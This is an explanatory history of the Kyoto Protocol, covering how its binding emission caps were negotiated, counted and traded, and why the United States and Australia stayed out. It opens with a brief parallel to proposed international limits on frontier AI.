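# The Kyoto Protocol's binding emission caps, the Copenhagen summit and what they imply for limits on AI

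## From the 1992 climate convention to the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is an international treaty that set legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Governments adopted it in Kyoto, Japan, on 11 December 1997, and it took effect on 16 February 2005. Its limits applied over fixed commitment periods, the first from 2008 to 2012 and the second from 2013 to 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Canada joined and later left, and Japan and Russia took no cap in the second period. Governments tried and failed to agree on a binding successor at a summit in Copenhagen in 2009. Some proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) also rely on binding international limits, and the state that hosts a leading developer could refuse those limits much as the United States refused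 Kyoto's.

The Kyoto Protocol was built on a much looser treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Governments adopted the convention in New York on 9 May 1992 and opened it for signature at the Rio Earth Summit the following month.

### What the 1992 convention required

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements. Sue Biniaz, the lead climate lawyer at the US State Department for nearly three decades, said on a podcast from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program that such treaties require little of states so that as many as possible will join, and that the stringent provisions come later. The climate convention fits that description. Its objective is to avoid dangerous human interference with the climate system, and in 1992 scientists had no agreed figure for what "dangerous"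 meant. It created an annual meeting of all member states, the Conference of the Parties (COP), and obliged members in general terms to take appropriate measures.

A more specific provision gave the industrialised and former communist states listed in the convention's Annex I the aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. When the European Community (1994) approved the convention, it described these states as committing themselves to take measures to limit emissions "with the aim of" reaching that level. Only the measures were obligatory, so a state that took them and still missed 1990 levels broke no obligation. Biniaz called the provision's paragraphs convoluted and suspected that clearer wording would have been unacceptable to someone.

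The target was left vague so that the United States would join. The European Community, Japan and most other countries had wanted a firm target for carbon dioxide, but the United States had opposed one. Biniaz recalled that Republicans in the administration and the Senate were comfortable once the number was non-binding, and the Senate approved the convention by voice vote, practically unanimously. Most of the complaints came from Democrats who wanted a binding target. Republican senators obtained an assurance, which Biniaz described as "not ironclad", that any later agreement with binding targets would come back to the Senate. The Senate set out its conditions for such an agreement in a 1997 vote, a few months before Kyoto.

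European governments went further. In a declaration attached to the convention, the Community and its members reaffirmed their separate goal of stabilising carbon dioxide emissions at 1990 levels by 2000 across the Community as a whole. The United Nations' depositary record, *Convention-cadre des Nations Unies sur les changements climatiques*, reproduces the declaration.

### How a state joins a treaty, and how a protocol hangs on a convention

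States join a treaty in stages, and the gaps between those stages shaped much of Kyoto's history. A state that signs shows support for the text and an intention to consider joining, but signing alone does not bind it to the treaty's main duties. It binds itself by a later formal act, ratification, which some governments call acceptance or approval. A state that never signed can join directly by accession. Each joining state deposits its document with the Secretary-General of the United Nations, the treaty's depositary, whose register is the authority on who joined and when. In the United States, the president signs, the Senate must consent by a two-thirds vote, and the president can still decide not to ratify.

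A treaty enters into force, becoming law for its parties, only once it meets the conditions it sets for itself. The 1992 climate convention needed only 50 ratifications and a wait of 90 days, as the *Summary of the First Conference of the Parties* records, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994, less than two years after adoption. The Kyoto Protocol set a harder test, based on both the number of ratifying states and their share of emissions, and meeting it took almost seven years.

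A protocol is a separate treaty made under a convention, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Kyoto borrowed its objective, its basic definitions and its annual conference from the convention, and only members of the convention could sign it. Membership does not run the other way. A state can sit in the convention, attend every conference and owe nothing under the protocol, which was the American position throughout Kyoto's life. (The United States has since moved to leave the convention as well; it gave notice on 27 February 2026, with effect a year later.)

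Negotiators could have amended the convention itself instead of writing a protocol. India Environment Portal's *Mandate for a green globe* reports that delegates at the third negotiating session were still discussing which form new commitments should take. Either way, the convention required that all members receive the proposed text at least six months before adoption. For a conference due to open on 1 December 1997, they had to receive it in the six UN languages by 1 June.

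### The Berlin Mandate

The first Conference of the Parties met in Berlin from 28 March to 7 April 1995, about a year after the convention took effect. Its main task was to review whether the aim for 2000 was enough. It reached its decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, in the early hours of the last day, according to ecbi's *Process and Substance*, a recollection by the Swedish chief negotiator who had chaired the working group on the question.

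The fullest account of what followed is *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an article-by-article history written for the convention's secretariat by an eyewitness and checked by the chairman of the talks. According to this history, the Mandate declared the existing commitments "not adequate" and opened negotiations on action after 2000. For Annex I states, the new agreement was to "elaborate policies and measures" and set quantified objectives for limiting and reducing emissions. For all other members, the talks were to "not introduce any new commitments", only to reaffirm and advance the general duties that all members already had.

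Governments had settled which countries would have caps before anyone had proposed a final figure for any of them. The split followed the convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". It meant that the chairman had no mandate to bargain over caps for developing countries, however large their emissions might become, and that any state objecting to the split also had to object to the terms of the negotiation itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* reported early concern in Congress that these terms could put the United States at a disadvantage in world markets. A draft article on voluntary commitments by non-Annex I states did appear during the talks, but Depledge lists it among the articles that negotiators deleted.

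The negotiating group met eight times between August 1995 and October 1997 under Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, an Argentine ambassador. For the first year and a half, delegates worked only from collections and summaries of each other's proposals. Estrada asked for permission to write a negotiating text in December 1996 but did not get it until March 1997. The text followed in April, less than eight months before the Kyoto conference. At the conference, Estrada took over the group on numerical targets.

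### Three designs, and why dated targets won

Governments had been arguing about the form of climate commitments since the talks on the convention, and three designs were in play.

A treaty based on targets and timetables sets how much each state must cut its emissions and by when, but lets the state choose how. The most ambitious proposal came from the Alliance of Small Island States, whose members are threatened by rising seas. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996) describes the alliance's proposal that industrialised countries cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, which the Berlin conference agreed to consider. The European Union also wanted binding targets. The United States, which had refused them in 1992, accepted the principle in July 1996, provided that states could choose their own methods and trade emission allowances. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby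 of large American companies, urged the US government to oppose any set targets, according to the encyclopedia article *Berlin Mandate*.

Common policies and measures would have reached further into domestic affairs, because the treaty would have prescribed actions for every capped state to adopt, such as efficiency standards, fuel taxes or an end to certain subsidies. The European Union wanted some of these to be compulsory, partly so that no member's industry would pay a tax that its competitors did not. The United States led the opposition, arguing that governments should be free to choose the cheapest cuts at home. At the third session, developing countries raised the concern that such measures might become barriers to their exports.

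Under pledge and review, each government sets its own pledge, and the treaty requires it to report and submit to review. Japan had suggested the idea in 1991, during the talks on the convention. It had no strong sponsor by 1995, but the convention already worked in a similar way, with general duties, a non-binding aim and national reports that others examined. The Berlin conference also adopted a decision on the review of the first reports from Annex I states, published alongside the Mandate in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its first session* (1995).

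The finding that existing commitments were "not adequate" strongly influenced the choice, because it applied to the loosest of the three designs. But governments made that finding five years before the convention's target date, and part of their complaint was that the convention contained nothing for the years after 2000. They replaced the loose commitments before there had been time to see whether they would work.

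Common measures survived into the final treaty, but only as a list of suggestions. Article 2, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), requires each capped state to implement policies and measures "in accordance with its national circumstances, such as" eight examples, which range from energy efficiency to methane recovery. The parties need to address coordination of these policies only if they later decide it would be beneficial, and even then they must only "consider ways and means". Article 2 also requires capped states to strive to minimise effects on international trade, which answers the developing countries' worry. Under Article 3, by contrast, capped states "shall, individually or jointly, ensure" that their emissions do not exceed a fixed amount, calculated from each state's percentage.

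The ozone treaties also helped as a precedent. To protect the ozone layer, governments had agreed a framework convention in Vienna in 1985 and then the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set dated cuts in the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals. They tightened those cuts in 1990. The preamble in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* recalls both agreements, and Kyoto's own articles cover only greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", so the climate negotiators were working around the ozone treaty. The ozone example may not have decided the outcome, but the sequence of convention, protocol and dated cuts was familiar, and by the mid-1990s it was the obvious success to copy. The two problems were less alike than they looked, because the ozone chemicals came from a small number of producers who could develop substitutes, while carbon dioxide comes from almost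 everything an industrial economy does.

Targets also offered each camp something. The islands and the Europeans got binding numbers. The Americans kept control over methods and gained a basis for trading, since a state can sell allowances only if it has a cap. This probably best explains why negotiators chose targets over common measures, though it is an inference from the parties' positions and the final text.

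Kyoto is the standard example of a top-down model, in which states negotiate each other's targets together and bind themselves to them by treaty. In a bottom-up model, also called pledge and review, each state sets its own pledge, and the treaty requires it to report and be reviewed. Both labels are a little coarse because they tend to combine three questions that Biniaz separated in the interview with Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program: whether a commitment is legally binding, which states it covers, and how much it leaves to national discretion. The 1992 aim was non-binding, covered Annex I and left nearly everything to governments. Kyoto's caps were binding and also covered Annex I, but governments could only choose how to meet their targets, not set them on their own. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let each state set its own target again and required all its members to make pledges.

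### Timeline, 1992 to 2020

The dates of ratification and entry into force below come from the depositary's registers, chiefly the United Nations record for Kyoto. The last entry follows the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020). Popular chronologies sometimes differ, and some date Canada's ratification to 2004 instead of 2002.

- 9 May 1992: Governments adopt the climate convention in New York.
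- 15 October 1992: The United States ratifies the convention.
- 21 March 1994: The convention enters into force.
- 7 April 1995: The first Conference of the Parties adopts the Berlin Mandate.
- 11 December 1997: Governments adopt the Kyoto Protocol.
- 12 November 1998: The United States signs the Protocol, which it never ratifies.
- 31 May 2002: The European Union and its fifteen member states join the Protocol.
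- 4 June 2002: Japan joins.
- 17 December 2002: Canada ratifies.
- 18 November 2004: Russia ratifies.
- 16 February 2005: The Protocol enters into force.
- 12 December 2007: Australia ratifies.
- 1 January 2008: The first commitment period begins.
- December 2009: The Copenhagen summit ends without a binding successor.
- 15 December 2011: Canada gives notice of withdrawal, which takes effect a year later.
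- 8 December 2012: Governments adopt the Doha Amendment, which contains the caps for 2013 to 2020.
- December 2015: Governments adopt the Paris Agreement.
- 31 December 2020: The Doha Amendment enters into force, on the last day of the period it covers.

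## How the caps were set, counted and traded

At the core of the Kyoto Protocol is a multiplication. Annex B, a list at the end of the treaty, gives each capped country a target, written as a percentage of its emissions in a base year that is normally 1990. Article 3 converts that percentage into the country's assigned amount, the total tonnes of greenhouse gas it may emit over the commitment period:

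assigned amount = Annex B percentage × base-year emissions × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) in 1990 and has a target of 94 per cent may emit 0.94 × 100 × 5 = 470 Mt between 2008 and 2012, spread over the five years as it likes. The United States had argued for a multi-year total because weather and economic conditions make emissions vary from year to year. Depledge records that governments settled the point only at the Kyoto conference, partly because the Americans spoke of emission "budgets" and developing countries would not accept a term that implied a right to emit.

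### What the total includes

The cap covers carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, hydrofluorocarbons, perfluorocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride. Countries add the six together in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using each gas's global warming potential. This measures how much a tonne of the gas warms the planet compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. If a gas has a potential of 20, one tonne of it uses up 20 tonnes of the cap. A country can therefore emit more of one gas if it emits less of another. Revised potentials apply only to later commitment periods, so they do not change a cap already in force.

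On the eve of the conference, negotiators had still not settled how many gases the caps would cover, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks. The European Union and the developing countries wanted three gases, while the United States, Canada and Russia wanted all six. Emissions of the three industrial gases had risen in many countries since 1990, which was a problem for Japan in particular. The Americans proposed a 1995 base year for those gases. Norway objected because it had already cut its emissions of them and would have lost the credit. The final text lets each country choose 1990 or 1995 as the base year for these gases.

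Two further exceptions changed the base. Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania were already allowed under the climate convention to count from a year or period before their economies collapsed, and the Protocol kept that arrangement. If a country emitted 120 Mt in its chosen year and 100 Mt in 1990, a 94 per cent target gives it 564 Mt instead of 470 Mt. The second exception came from Australia in the negotiating committee's last meeting. A country whose land clearing and forestry were a net source of emissions in 1990 must add its emissions from land-use change to its base year, which enlarges its allowance. Estrada, who chaired the talks, read the sentence out and delegates adopted it without objection. All of these exceptions tended to raise the caps, since no country had a reason to choose a base year that gave it fewer tonnes.

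Article 3 also states a non-binding aim for the capped countries as a group to cut their overall emissions "by at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels". Several industrialised governments refused the word "shall" for a collective goal, and Estrada refused "with the aim of" because it was too close to the 1992 convention's wording. The secretariat then suggested "with a view to". The individual targets, including the American one, added up to a cut of 5.2 per cent.

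An even weaker interim milestone required each capped country to show "demonstrable progress" by 2005. An early draft had required countries to meet at least half of their commitment by then, but some delegates objected to setting a number. The treaty did not take effect until February 2005.

### How governments arrived at the numbers

Several governments had wanted a formula, and some proposed criteria that suited themselves. Australia, a large coal exporter, proposed weaker targets for countries with fast-growing populations and exports that depended heavily on fossil fuels. Norway, which relied on hydropower, and Iceland proposed weaker targets for countries that already used a lot of renewable energy. Switzerland wanted to base targets on emissions per head, and Brazil on each country's contribution to the build-up of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. The European Union and the United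 States at first preferred the same percentage for everyone, although the Europeans planned to divide their own target unequally among member states.

Governments agreed on neither a formula nor a uniform rate. On 8 December 1997, three days before the end of the conference, Estrada gave them until 15:00 the next day to hand him their numbers. None submitted a new one, so he issued his own list. He based it on earlier pledges and what he had heard of each government's latest position, and he aimed for the largest overall cut he could get. The European Union's 8 per cent cut, for example, was about halfway between its own proposal of 15 per cent and the American proposal of no change from 1990.

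The table shows how the main parties' numbers moved, as percentage changes from the base year. The opening proposals did not all cover the same gases, so their column is only a rough guide.

| Party | Opening proposal | Estrada's draft | Final target | Allowance for 2008–2012 per 100 Mt of base-year emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15 | −8 | −8 | 460 Mt |
| United States | 0 | −5 | −7 | 465 Mt |
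| Japan | −5 | −4.5 | −6 | 470 Mt |
| Canada | −3 | −5 | −6 | 470 Mt |
| Russia | 0 | −5 | 0 | 500 Mt |
| Ukraine | none | −5 | 0 | 500 Mt |
| New Zealand | −5 | 0 | 0 | 500 Mt |
| Australia | none | +5 | +8 | 540 Mt |

After ministers complained to Estrada about the draft, he left the column of targets blank in the next version. Near the end of the final meeting, he invited the industrialised countries to bring their numbers to the podium, and the secretariat typed them in. Delegates adopted the list without debate, although Iceland commented that its target, a 10 per cent increase, was unattainable, and Luxembourg requested a footnote on the European Union.

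Each government had to consent to its own target under Kyoto, but it chose that target under pressure from the others. Depledge's *The "top-down" Kyoto Protocol?* (2022) argues that the common description of Kyoto as a treaty that dictated targets from above is a caricature, because nobody imposed the targets on governments. *Politicization conflicts in global climate governance* goes further and calls the process unilateral, with each developed country writing down its own target. That overstates the point, because 32 of the 41 parties on Estrada's list kept the number he had drafted for them. Of the other nine, Canada, Japan, Norway and the United States accepted tougher targets. The European Union also insisted that it should not have to do more than other major players, and Estrada had promised comparable rates for the big economies.

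President George W. Bush said in 2001 that the targets were "arbitrary and not based upon science". He was right that no calculation linked them to a safe level of warming. The proposed formulas would not have provided that link either, because they only divided the work of limiting emissions among countries and did not determine how far total emissions had to fall.

Article 3 sets no caps for the years after 2012. It requires the parties to start considering them at least seven years before the end of the first commitment period. Article 21 bars any change to a country's entry in Annex B without its written consent.

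### The European Union's joint target

Article 4 allows a group of capped countries to pool their targets. Annex B lists each of the fifteen states then in the EU at 92 per cent, but they redistributed the total among themselves. Under the final agreement of June 1998, their targets ranged from a cut of 28 per cent for Luxembourg to an increase of 27 per cent for Portugal. For each 100 Mt of base-year emissions, Luxembourg could emit 360 Mt over the period and Portugal 635 Mt.

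If the group's total emissions stay within its combined assigned amount, every member counts as complying, including any that exceeded its own share. If the group exceeds that amount, each member is responsible for its own share. Members must notify the secretariat of the shares when they ratify, and the shares stay fixed for the whole period. The existing commitment did not change when more states joined the Union.

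Other countries accused the European Union of double standards because it opposed different targets for different countries while planning them for its own members. The first version of its internal plan, in early 1997, ranged from a 30 per cent cut to a 40 per cent increase. Australia responded by suggesting the same range for all industrialised countries.

### The accounting test and the three ways to buy units

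According to the UNFCCC secretariat's 2008 *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount*, a capped country complies if its emissions over the five-year commitment period do not exceed the amount its units permit. Each unit permits the emission of one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The total covers emissions from energy, industrial processes, solvents, agriculture and waste. A country starts with the units in its assigned amount, adds those it buys or earns, and subtracts those it sells or cancels.

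A country with units left over can ask to carry them into later periods under Article 3.13, a practice known as banking. Negotiators dropped an American proposal to let countries borrow from future periods. They also rejected Czech and Polish requests to credit cuts made before the first period.

Three flexibility mechanisms let a country meet its cap with units from abroad. The argument for them is that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever someone emits it, so countries should be free to pay for cuts where they cost least.

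Emissions trading, under Article 17, was the simplest of the protocol's three market mechanisms. One capped country could sell units to another, which left the total number of units unchanged. A country could buy as many units as it wanted, but it had to keep a minimum reserve in its account so that it could not sell units it would need later. Governments could also let companies trade, as the European Union did with its emissions trading system.

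Under joint implementation (Article 6), a capped country, or a company it authorised, paid for a project that cut emissions in another capped country and received units for the tonnes saved. The host had to convert those units out of its own allowance, so if it credited a cut that never happened, it lost units and still had the emissions to cover. A host short of units therefore had good reason to check its projects, but one with a large surplus had much less. Hosts that met all the reporting requirements could verify their own projects. Others had to use independent reviewers under an international committee.

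The clean development mechanism, under Article 12, also works through projects, but it places them in developing countries, which have no caps. The host country has no allowance to give up, so each credit is a new unit and raises the total that capped countries may emit. Suppose a Japanese company pays for a wind farm in India and receives credits for 1 Mt. If the wind farm replaced a coal plant that India would otherwise have built, a real reduction in India offsets Japan's extra 1 Mt. If India would have built the wind farm anyway, the world's emissions are 1 Mt higher than if Japan had met its cap at home. The treaty therefore requires reductions to be "additional to any that would occur in the absence of" the project. Independent auditors had to check each project, and an executive board had to register it before issuing credits. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the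 project, so the auditors had to judge an estimate.

Articles 6 and 17 both require purchases to be "supplemental" to action at home. According to the UNFCCC's manual, this means that domestic action must make up a significant part of a country's effort, but the parties never set a figure.

### Forests

Growing trees take in carbon dioxide, and cleared land releases it. Delegates at Kyoto could not agree to count forests the same way as power stations, because the data were poor and any rule would favour some countries over others. The protocol left forests out of most countries' base years but counted some of the carbon they took in or released during the commitment period.

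Under Article 3.3, every capped country must count new planting, replanting and deforestation that people have directly caused since 1990. The country issues itself extra units if these activities take in more carbon than they release, and must cancel units if they release more.

Article 3.4 left the treatment of other activities, such as managing existing forests, cropland and grazing land, to a later decision. The draft applied that decision only from the second period, but Japan asked in the final meeting to be allowed to use it in the first. Estrada refused, then relented when he learned that the European Union and the United States supported Japan. Governments therefore accepted their caps before they knew how much forest credit they could claim against them. The later rules let each country choose which of these activities to count in the first period, but limited the credit from forest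 management. Counting forest management became compulsory in the second period, according to the UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amounts* (2017), a draft guide to the revised rules.

Because the base year mostly excluded forests, a country could earn credit for a forest that was already absorbing carbon in 1990 and kept doing so. The ceiling limited this credit but did not eliminate it.

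### A worked example, and the origin of hot air

Suppose that countries A and B each emitted 100 Mt in the base year. Country A has a target of 94 per cent of that level, and country B has a target of 100 per cent, the same as Russia's. Country A still emits 100 Mt a year, as it would have without a treaty. Country B's economy collapsed in the 1990s, and it now emits 88 Mt a year. Country A buys the units it needs from country B.

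| Mt over five years | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Units received | 470 | 500 |
| Emissions | 500 | 440 |
| Shortfall or surplus | 30 short | 60 spare |
| Units after the sale | 500 | 470 |
| Units left to bank | 0 | 30 |

Both countries comply. Country A has not cut its emissions, and country B's fell because factories closed. A has paid B, and B can save its remaining 30 units for a later period or sell them to someone else.

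In this example, trading leaves the total number of units unchanged, as the treaty requires, but it raises emissions. Without the sale, A would have had to cut 30 Mt, and the two countries together would have emitted 910 Mt. With the sale they emit 940 Mt, because A uses units that B had no other use for in that period.

Former communist states held surplus units because their emissions had fallen with their economies, and these units became known as hot air. The surplus came partly from lenient targets, which a footnote in Depledge's 2022 article gives as its cause. Estrada had drafted a 5 per cent cut for Russia and Ukraine, but both ended with no cut, which gave them an extra 25 Mt for every 100 Mt of base-year emissions. The base year mattered at least as much. In the example, a 5 per cent cut would have left country B with 475 units and emissions of 440 Mt, so it would still have had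 35 units to sell. Only a target set against its emissions after the collapse would have removed the surplus. Governments knew about the collapse when they set the targets, since they had granted the four earlier base years in 1996.

One reason to accept the surplus was that former communist countries wanted room for their economies to recover. Russia had argued for holding their emissions at 1990 levels until their income per head caught up with that of other industrialised countries. In the example, a recovery to 100 Mt a year would have used up all of country B's units. Negotiators had to guess in 1997 how much emissions would recover by 2012, and a fixed cap did not adjust if they guessed wrong.

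### Checking the numbers

At least a year before the period began, each capped country had to have a national system for estimating its emissions. It then had to submit an emissions inventory by 15 April every year. It also had to run a national registry, an electronic database that recorded every unit it held, each with its own serial number. When a country issued or transferred units, the international transaction log, a central computer system run by the secretariat, checked the transaction against the rules and blocked it if it broke them.

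Teams of experts reviewed each country's reports. If they found a gap or a poor method in an inventory, they first gave the country a chance to fix it, and could then recommend replacing the figure with a cautious estimate of their own. Adjustments lowered emissions figures for the base year, which shrank the country's allowance, and raised them for the commitment period. A country that kept poor records could also lose the right to use the flexibility mechanisms.

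Austria's checks took 16 months, though reviewers raised no problems. It sent in its first report in December 2006, the reviewers published theirs in August 2007, and Austria became eligible to use all three mechanisms in April 2008, according to a UNFCCC record. Reviewers questioned how Croatia had calculated its assigned amount and sent the case to the treaty's Compliance Committee, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2009). By then they had completed the first reviews of 37 other capped parties.

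## The entry-into-force rule and the United States' refusal

Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol would take effect 90 days after it met two conditions. At least 55 members of the climate convention had to ratify it, and they had to include Annex I countries (industrialised and former communist states) that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries, which had no caps, could supply most of the 55 ratifications, but their emissions did not count towards the second condition. This kind of rule protects states that ratify early from being bound by caps while most of their competitors have none.

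The emissions figures came from the national reports that 34 Annex I states had submitted by the day governments adopted the treaty. Ukraine had a cap but had not yet reported, so its ratification counted towards the 55 states but not the 55 per cent. The European Union's ratification did not count in addition to those of its members. Article 26 prohibited reservations, which exempt a joining state from part of a treaty, so no government could join and decline its target.

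### Who could block the treaty

Countries that stayed out could keep the treaty from taking effect only if together they had produced more than 45 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions. No single country had produced that much. The United States emitted 4,957 Mt of carbon dioxide in 1990 out of a total of 13,728 Mt, or 36.1 per cent. It could have blocked the treaty alone only if the threshold for entry into force had been above 63.9 per cent.

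| Countries that stay out | Their share of 1990 emissions (%) | Share left (%) | Can the treaty take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 17.4 | 82.6 | Yes |
| The fifteen EU states | 24.2 | 75.8 | Yes |
| United States | 36.1 | 63.9 | Yes |
| United States and Australia | 38.2 | 61.8 | Yes |
| United States and Japan | 44.7 | 55.3 | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 46.8 | 53.2 | No |
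| United States and Russia | 53.5 | 46.5 | No |

The United States' refusal left the other countries with a margin of 8.9 percentage points. Russia's share was almost twice that, so Russia gained a veto. Japan, at 8.5 per cent, fell just short of one, but would have had a veto if Australia also stayed out. If Japan stayed out with the United States, even Denmark could have blocked the treaty by refusing too.

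Article 25 based these weights on 1990 emissions, so Russia kept its full weight even though its emissions had since fallen with its economy. If the United States refused to ratify, Russia could decide whether countries with much harder targets would be bound by them.

### The Senate's two conditions

The American refusal began before the treaty was adopted. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists five senators as not voting. Joe Biden, Edward Kennedy and Barbara Boxer were among those who voted in favour.

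The text, the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), advised that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that failed either of two tests:

- If the agreement set new emission limits for Annex I countries, it also had to set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".
- The agreement must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States".

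The Senate also asked for a detailed analysis of an agreement's costs and of any laws needed to carry it out. The resolution had no legal force because it only expressed the "sense of the Senate". But 34 of the Senate's 100 members could block the two-thirds vote that any treaty needs, and this resolution had 65 sponsors.

The Senate's condition on developing countries contradicted the Berlin Mandate, which had ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I. Byrd called the mandate "a fundamental blunder", and American negotiators could satisfy the Senate only by reopening it.

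Despite their vote, the senators disagreed about climate science and about what to require of developing countries. In the debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record (1997), Hagel said that scientists had not come close to showing that global warming was a problem. Byrd thought human activity was probably changing the climate and wanted countries to act at once. He did not ask developing countries to match rich countries' targets. Their first commitments could be modest and vary with their level of development, but they had to be binding and start immediately. John Kerry, a Democrat from Massachusetts, interpreted the condition more loosely than Byrd and thought a developing country could take several years longer to reach its goal if it was making progress in good faith. Kerry also said that some of the sponsors did not want any treaty.

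Kerry and Hagel also disagreed about emissions trading. Kerry called it vital for keeping American costs down, while Hagel opposed it in any form. The 95 votes therefore came from opponents of any treaty as well as from senators who wanted a broader one. Kyoto did not meet even the loosest of these readings, because Kerry also wanted every country to make a legally binding commitment by a fixed date.

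### Clinton's claim to have met the resolution

President Bill Clinton announced his negotiating position on 22 October 1997. The United States would accept a binding target of returning to 1990 emission levels between 2008 and 2012, but it would not take on binding obligations "unless key developing nations meaningfully participate in this effort". It also wanted emissions trading and credits for projects abroad.

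Kerry told the Senate the next day, 23 October, that this was "completely within the framework" of the resolution (Congressional Record, 1997, which also contains Clinton's speech). The resolution required commitments from developing countries in "the protocol or other agreement", and Kerry took this to mean that a separate agreement could contain them. He also pointed out that the Senate had objected only to serious economic harm, and Clinton's plan relied on markets and new technology to keep costs low. An opponent replied the same day that the position "falls woefully short", in a speech reproduced by govinfo, the US government's online document service.

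The opponent had the better case. "Meaningfully participate" did not require a schedule, a limit or a deadline, and "key" nations meant only some developing countries. In the resolution, "other agreement" most naturally means whichever document would bind the United States, and the July debate supports that reading. Wendell Ford of Kentucky had explicitly rejected the State Department's plan for a protocol at Kyoto and a second agreement later. Byrd had warned negotiators not to settle for "vague promises to return to a future negotiation". Clinton's position could meet the resolution only if the United States stayed out until developing countries accepted scheduled limits, and he did not ask them for any.

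The administration also had reason to think that Kyoto would not produce such commitments. Hagel told the Senate on 3 October that Under Secretary of State Tim Wirth had briefed senators that week and called it "very unlikely" that any treaty signed at Kyoto would include developing nations (Congressional Record, 1997). Hagel opposed the treaty, but his account fits the Berlin Mandate and the outcome of the conference.

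### Signature without submission

At Kyoto, the United States accepted a 7 per cent cut, which on paper was tougher than the target Clinton had announced seven weeks earlier, but it obtained no commitments from developing countries. A speech by Byrd in the Congressional Record (1998) names six senators who attended the talks, including Hagel and Kerry.

The administration treated the treaty as unfinished. Stuart Eizenstat, who had led the American delegation, promised diplomatic pressure to bring developing countries in. In a February 1998 newspaper article, *Curbing Global Warming, Not Prosperity*, he repeated that the United States should not assume binding obligations until those countries participated. He argued that if it walked away, it would lose the chance to complete the work. Officials also prepared questions and answers, now in the National Security Archive, denying any plan to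 sign the treaty and then bypass the Senate.

The economic case also depended on terms that governments had not yet agreed on. In March 1998 the president's Council of Economic Advisers told Congress that a full authoritative analysis was not yet possible. Its testimony, published by the White House (1998), listed international trading, credit for forests and "meaningful developing country participation" among the key elements of the agreement and the administration's policy.

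The United States signed the treaty on 12 November 1998, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. *Senate Hearing 106-808* records that in autumn 2000 a senator who had been at Kyoto told an administration witness that the treaty's text "directly conflicts with" the resolution. Three years of diplomacy had not changed the part of the treaty the Senate objected to most.

### Bush's rejection

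George W. Bush became president in January 2001 and rejected the treaty within weeks. In a letter to Hagel and three other Republican senators on 13 March, the White House's *Text of a Letter from the President* (2001), he objected that the treaty exempted "80 percent of the world", including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. He cited the 95-0 vote as evidence of a clear consensus that Kyoto was unfair and ineffective. This overstated what the vote showed, because the Senate had voted before the treaty existed and several of the 95 senators wanted a treaty.

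Later that month, Christine Todd Whitman, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, told reporters that the protocol was dead as far as the administration was concerned, according to a press report reposted by Global Policy Forum. The Senate never voted on the treaty because no president submitted it, though the same report makes the common mistake of saying that the Senate refused to ratify it. On 29 March Bush repeated his objections beside the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, according to edie's *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*.

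The United States had never joined the treaty, so it could not withdraw. Bush announced that his government would not seek ratification, and American delegates stopped taking an active part in the talks on Kyoto's rules.

### Australia's delay

Australia also stayed out for most of the treaty's first decade, for partly different reasons. John Howard's government objected that developing countries had no limits, that the treaty left out most of the world's emissions and that the United States had not ratified it. Howard still intended to meet Australia's target, which was one of the most lenient in Annex B.

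The cost of the target therefore cannot have been Howard's only reason for refusing. Joining would also have made the target enforceable and tied Australia to negotiations on later caps. It would have bound Australia to a treaty that the United States had rejected, so the American refusal had become an argument for other countries to refuse.

Australia ratified after a change of government. Kevin Rudd signed the ratification document on 3 December 2007, immediately after taking office as prime minister, and the United Nations received it nine days later. The treaty took effect for Australia the following March, more than two months into the first commitment period.

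### Why the United States stayed out

The exemption of competitors is the most consistently documented explanation for the refusal. It appears in the Senate's resolution, in the speeches of senators who disagreed about most other issues, and in Bush's letter. Some analysis also supported it. Hagel quoted a draft study for the Department of Energy on six energy-intensive industries, including steel, aluminium and cement, which concluded that limits on these industries in participating countries would mainly move output, jobs and emissions to countries without limits. Byrd cited projections that China's coal use would rise by 111 per cent between 1995 and 2015, compared with 22 per cent for the United States.

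But the exemption was probably not the only obstacle. In the same letter, Bush also opposed mandatory carbon dioxide limits on American power plants. He cited a Department of Energy analysis that such limits would push generators from coal to gas and raise electricity prices, a concern that scheduled limits for China would not have removed. Coal then supplied more than half of the country's electricity.

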